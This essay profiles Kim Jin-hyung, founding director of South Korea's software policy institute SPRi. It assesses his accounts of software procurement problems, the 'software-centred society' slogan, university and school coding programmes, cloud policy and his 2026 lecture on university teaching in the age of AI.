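A program is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so a software firm normally makes its profit from the second customer onwards. Suppose a firm spends 900 million won on a system and a ministry pays 1 billion for it. Selling the same system to five more agencies at 300 million each would bring in another 1.5 billion at little extra cost. If the ministry holds the resale rights, the firm makes only 100 million in profit, which it can lose through a single delay.

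Kim also complains that, on public contracts, agencies did not let developers work remotely and paid nothing for code a firm had already written. He says this turned programming into a "3D" job, meaning dirty, difficult and dangerous. He had urged his students to start companies, and he describes what happened to some of them as a collective beating by a society that didn't understand software. Those who went into computer games and internet portals did better, which he attributes to less exposure to piracy and public purchasing. Their success supports his diagnosis, though games and portals also had a fast-growing market.

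In the same issue, Chae Hyo-geun of the Korea IT Service Industry Association agrees with much of this. In SPRi's *풍부한 SW통계와 다각적인 해석으로 나아가길*, he says that firms cannot resell what they build for a ministry and that public projects pay poorly. He attributes the resale problem to building systems to one customer's requirements, whereas Kim blames the contracts. Chae also remembers strong government support and a lively industry until the early 2000s, a much more positive account than Kim's.

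Chae represents firms that would gain from better contracts. But he gives a good reason, which Kim leaves out, for having a state institute: companies that depend on public contracts can't risk criticising their customer.

### An institute attached to an agency

Kim's opportunity came when he helped make government policy, as a single ministry was taking over science, technology and communications. He argued that officials first had to understand software's value to society, and that the department in charge of software needed its own researchers.

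SPRi (2016) dates Kim's appointment to December 2013 and the start of operations to 31 March 2014. The institute had already prepared a public forum for 25 March, and the slides, SPRi's *SW산업 활성화* (2014), include an appeal for researchers to join. The forum was the first of ten on reviving the software industry, and the second topic was Kim's main grievance, the reform of public IT projects. He was still director in December 2014 and had left by April 2019.

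SPRi calls itself a national research institute. Kim says more specifically that it began as an annex of an agency that carries out policy, because the government was very reluctant to found another state-funded institute. He does not name the agency, but it was probably the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs software programmes for the ministry and supplied a speaker for the second forum. South Korea's older communications policy institute, founded in 1985, belongs instead to a research council under the prime minister's office.

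Kim still regrets the arrangement, though he doesn't explain what harm it did. One obvious risk is that an annex has to judge its parent's programmes. SPRi also depended on the ministry for money. The ministry's ICT promotion fund paid for a legal study that SPRi published in January 2016, although the study carries a notice that the opinions are the researcher's own. None of this proves that SPRi softened its findings.

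His other regret is about what happened after AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Kim says that several state institutes fought for control of AI policy, realised that software mattered too, and moved into SPRi's field, which greatly weakened its position. He doesn't name the institutes, and this is a former director's view of his rivals. Chae, in the same issue, still calls SPRi the country's only think tank for software policy. Both men could be right if the other institutes worked on software without specialising in it.

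### The software-centred society

Kim says his strongest memory of the job is launching the slogan "software-centred society" and bringing the president to a ceremony to declare it. The journalist Park Su-ryeon gives the leading role to Choi Yang-hee, reporting in *기존 산업에는 SW 경쟁력 입히는 정책 펼 것* that Choi declared the software-centred society just after he took over the science ministry in July 2014, and announced plans for each ministry to carry it out. The ministry's head of software policy told Park that the phrase meant a society that makes its living from software.

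In forum slides dated March, about four months before Choi took office, SPRi described itself as designing the software-centred society. So SPRi was using the slogan under Kim before Choi declared it. That fits Kim's account well, though it doesn't show who coined the phrase.

The slogan spread quickly. SPRi renamed its magazine after it that October, and the science ministry planned 25 events for a Software Week in December. But the week was already in its fourth year, and the number of events is a measure of publicity. Kim also describes this part of his work as publicity.

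### Universities and schools

Kim says he planned the software-centred universities programme, under which the state pays selected universities to reform their computing courses and teach software to students of other subjects. He was interested in the idea before the programme began. In December 2014 he wrote a column for SPRi's *월간 SW중심사회* about CS50, Harvard's introductory computer science course. It had drawn 820 students that term, although it was known to be hard and most of them didn't have to take it.

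The programme began in the second half of 2015. By the time Park Jae-deuk of Korea University described it in *세상의 문제를 창의적으로 해결하는 가치혁신추구형 SW인재 양성*, the ministry had chosen 14 universities to teach software across the whole campus and offer courses to the public. Sungkyunkwan University puts the total for the first phase at 41. South Korea has several times as many universities, so Kim exaggerates if he means that all of them now teach coding to every student.

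The universities' plans went beyond extra classes. Kim Ju-ho explains in *실전적 인재 양성을 통한 ICT 창조 경제 실현* that Sogang wanted to rewrite its curriculum around the needs of industry and change how it admitted students and assessed professors. Lee Kang-woo of Dongguk, which joined in 2016, describes similar aims in *열린 Software 교육, 참 Software 인재 양성*. Both accounts come from universities that had won the money, and they describe intentions, so they can't show how much programming students in subjects such as history learned.

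Kim has given two different verdicts on compulsory software lessons in schools. In an April 2019 talk about the future of SPRi, he named the lessons and the software-centred universities as the most successful IT policies. In October 2022 he said that the lessons had started but weren't working properly in classrooms, and he regretted not having pushed harder, for example with a law to support them.

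The two statements are consistent if the first is about getting the policy adopted and the second is about carrying it out in the classroom, but "most successful" was still premature. In 2019 Kim concluded that such policies have to be part of a national plan that goes beyond the IT ministry. The later trouble supports his conclusion, because an IT ministry can promote software lessons but doesn't staff the schools.

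Kim says the main problem is teachers. Pupil numbers are falling, so there is strong resistance to hiring more staff for one subject. The government prefers to retrain existing teachers, which he thinks is difficult. He proposes using practical instructors, such as developers returning from a career break, who would take education courses and then run classes much as university teaching assistants do.

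SPRi's then director, Park Hyun-je, wrote in *&lt;SW중심사회&gt; 100호 발간을 맞이하여*, his foreword to the same issue, that the government had decided to double the hours of software teaching in primary and middle schools. Kim had also asked for more hours, but doubling them without adding teachers would make the teacher shortage worse.

### Public purchasing and the cloud

On purchasing, Kim says only that he is proud of his efforts. One of them was a column in the October 2014 issue of SPRi's *월간 SW중심사회*, calling on the state to assess how public IT projects would affect the software industry before starting them. He opened with the proverb that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. For example, a ministry that gives away a useful program may ruin a small firm that was selling one.

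Legal reform took much longer. The main software law dated from 1987. According to SPRi's study of the reform, *SW진흥법 입법지원연구* (2019), parliament had amended the law about ten times since a full rewrite in 2000, mostly to regulate public projects. An SPRi issue report proposed splitting it into one law to promote software and another for public contracts. In August 2017 the ministry set up a task force to rewrite the law again, partly to support the 2014 strategy. It sent a bill to parliament in November 2018, five months late and with many changes.

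The Ministry of Science and ICT (2020) dates the new law to 9 June 2020, more than a year after Kim left. SPRi's research may have helped, but the credit belongs to many people. The effort also began before the institute existed. SPRi's *SW + 산업∙제도* (2019), a talk on five years of its legal research, lists government plans for the industry from 1996, 1998 and 2000.

In 2022 Chae credited the new law with attempts to set more realistic deadlines and limits on the scope of public projects. But he said prices, cost estimates and the attitudes of public buyers were still among the unsolved problems. He asked SPRi for larger and longer studies of them, and found its statistics on particular issues rather thin.

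Kim put more hope in cloud services. When software runs on the supplier's servers and customers pay for access, customers have no copy to pirate and the supplier doesn't need to hand over the source code. He thought this could solve the industry's old problems all at once, and worked to get the government to buy services instead of programs. South Korea passed a law to promote cloud computing in 2015. Seven years later, Kim complained that neither the government nor companies properly understood buying software this way.

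Chae says that foreign suppliers dominate the South Korean cloud market. A Korean firm that keeps the rights to its program still has to compete for customers, now with some of the largest companies in the world.

### AIRI, Incheon and a book for general readers

By April 2019 Kim headed the Korean AI research institute, AIRI. In his talk that month he doesn't mention who founded or funded it.

By October 2022 he was president of Incheon Jaeneung University. He described its mission as preparing people for an age of AI, in which machines quickly destroy old jobs and new jobs appear only if workers can adapt. He wanted every graduate to be able to use AI in any job. He said that educating the next generation mattered most for creating jobs, but that retraining current workers was also important.

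He also appears to have written a popular introduction to AI, whose title the bookseller Librairie Coréenne translates as *AI's Strongest Class*. Extracts from the book closely follow his 2019 slides. Both describe the automatic diagnosis of a diabetic eye disease as being as easy as weighing a patient, explain that a good work of art must be original without standing out so much that it puts people off, and give 500 million won as the price of a portrait made by AI.

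Kim probably finished the book between mid-2020 and early 2022, since it mentions the language model GPT-3, released in 2020, and calls Moon Jae-in president, a post he left in May 2022. The middle part explains how AI systems work, including the limits of deep learning, and the last part covers jobs, education and international competition. At least one prediction now looks too confident, since the book repeats a forecast that AI would automate 80% of doctors' work within ten years.

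### Advice to SPRi in 2019

Kim wanted SPRi to become an AI policy institute and absorb related policy institutes. He had argued earlier in the talk that software and AI were now the same thing, and that a country needs a strong software base to do AI well. He repeated the point in the 2022 interview, criticising professors and officials who treat AI as a separate technology and set up new organisations for it.

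He asked the institute to promote AI on the basis of accurate technical knowledge, and to explain its limits as well as its powers. He covered both in his own slides, which open with self-driving cars and a debating machine and then turn to whether AI systems are fair, robust and interpretable. He also wanted research good enough to prevent policy mistakes, and a strategy that suited South Korea's modest position. He quoted estimates that the country had about 1% of the world's AI specialists, and showed that the number of computing places at Seoul National University had fallen from 90 to 55.

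Kim's list of failed policies includes excessive protection of personal data, government interference in developers' pay, and dependence on official digital certificates and ActiveX, a Microsoft browser technology. He concluded that South Korea should follow global standards and adapt quickly. He also criticised subsidies for opening new university departments. This is consistent with his support for the software-centred universities, because that programme was meant to change teaching across a university, which a new department doesn't do.

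SPRi began working on AI but kept its old name. SPRi's *AI, ON!* (2025) reports on a forum about AI talent that the institute held in September 2025. Its magazine was still called *Software-Centred Society* in 2026, when it printed Kim Deok-hyeon's *AI 인재 양성을 위한 시스템 접근과 플랫폼 구축 제안*, a proposal for training AI specialists. The merger Kim Jin-hyung wanted had not happened by then. South Korea had instead gained another body, the AI Safety Research Institute. Asia Business Daily names Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University as its first director.

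### What universities should teach, March 2026

Kim is now an emeritus professor in KAIST's School of Computing, the only post he lists on the title slide of his March 2026 lecture there. In the lecture, he argues that AI is taking over much of what universities used to test. Students can submit essays or programs written by a model, and professors increasingly rely on AI for marking. A degree is therefore weaker evidence of what its holder can do, and some employers look at practical skills instead.

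He expects memory, fast calculation and the ability to follow a set procedure to lose value. He thinks universities should teach students to ask good questions, check the answers and take responsibility for decisions. He wants professors to design questions instead of explaining solutions, and to assess how students reached a result. In one of his examples, a class studies why cities are hotter than the countryside around them. Students use a chatbot to identify the main causes, then build a simulation of how the heat spreads, then return to the chatbot for help interpreting the results and drafting a policy proposal. They have to define the problem themselves and defend the conclusion.

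The lecture makes many claims about AI systems as they stood in March 2026 or earlier. Kim reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 did better on a medical test than human experts who were not yet licensed, and that general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. He also describes systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and write papers. In 2019 he had shown a survey in which experts estimated that AI would match AI researchers in 2103.

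Kim recommends checking AI output mainly because he considers hallucination impossible to eliminate. In one comparison on his slides, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest factual accuracy of the models tested but a hallucination rate of 88%. Both figures can be right if the 88% covers only questions the model fails to answer correctly, which would mean that in those cases it usually makes up an answer instead of admitting that it does not know. Kim lists Gemini itself among the sources for these figures, so they need checking too.

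Kim's case for making people responsible for AI's results is stronger than his case for having them check its answers. One of his remedies for hallucination is to have several models check each other's answers, and as the models improve at this, graduates will have less checking to do. He also says that AI can offer options but cannot decide, which is hard to reconcile with his description of agents that plan and carry out whole tasks. His better reason for keeping people in charge is that someone has to answer for the result. This remains true however capable the models become. He gives examples of courses but no results to show that his kind of teaching produces graduates who make better decisions.
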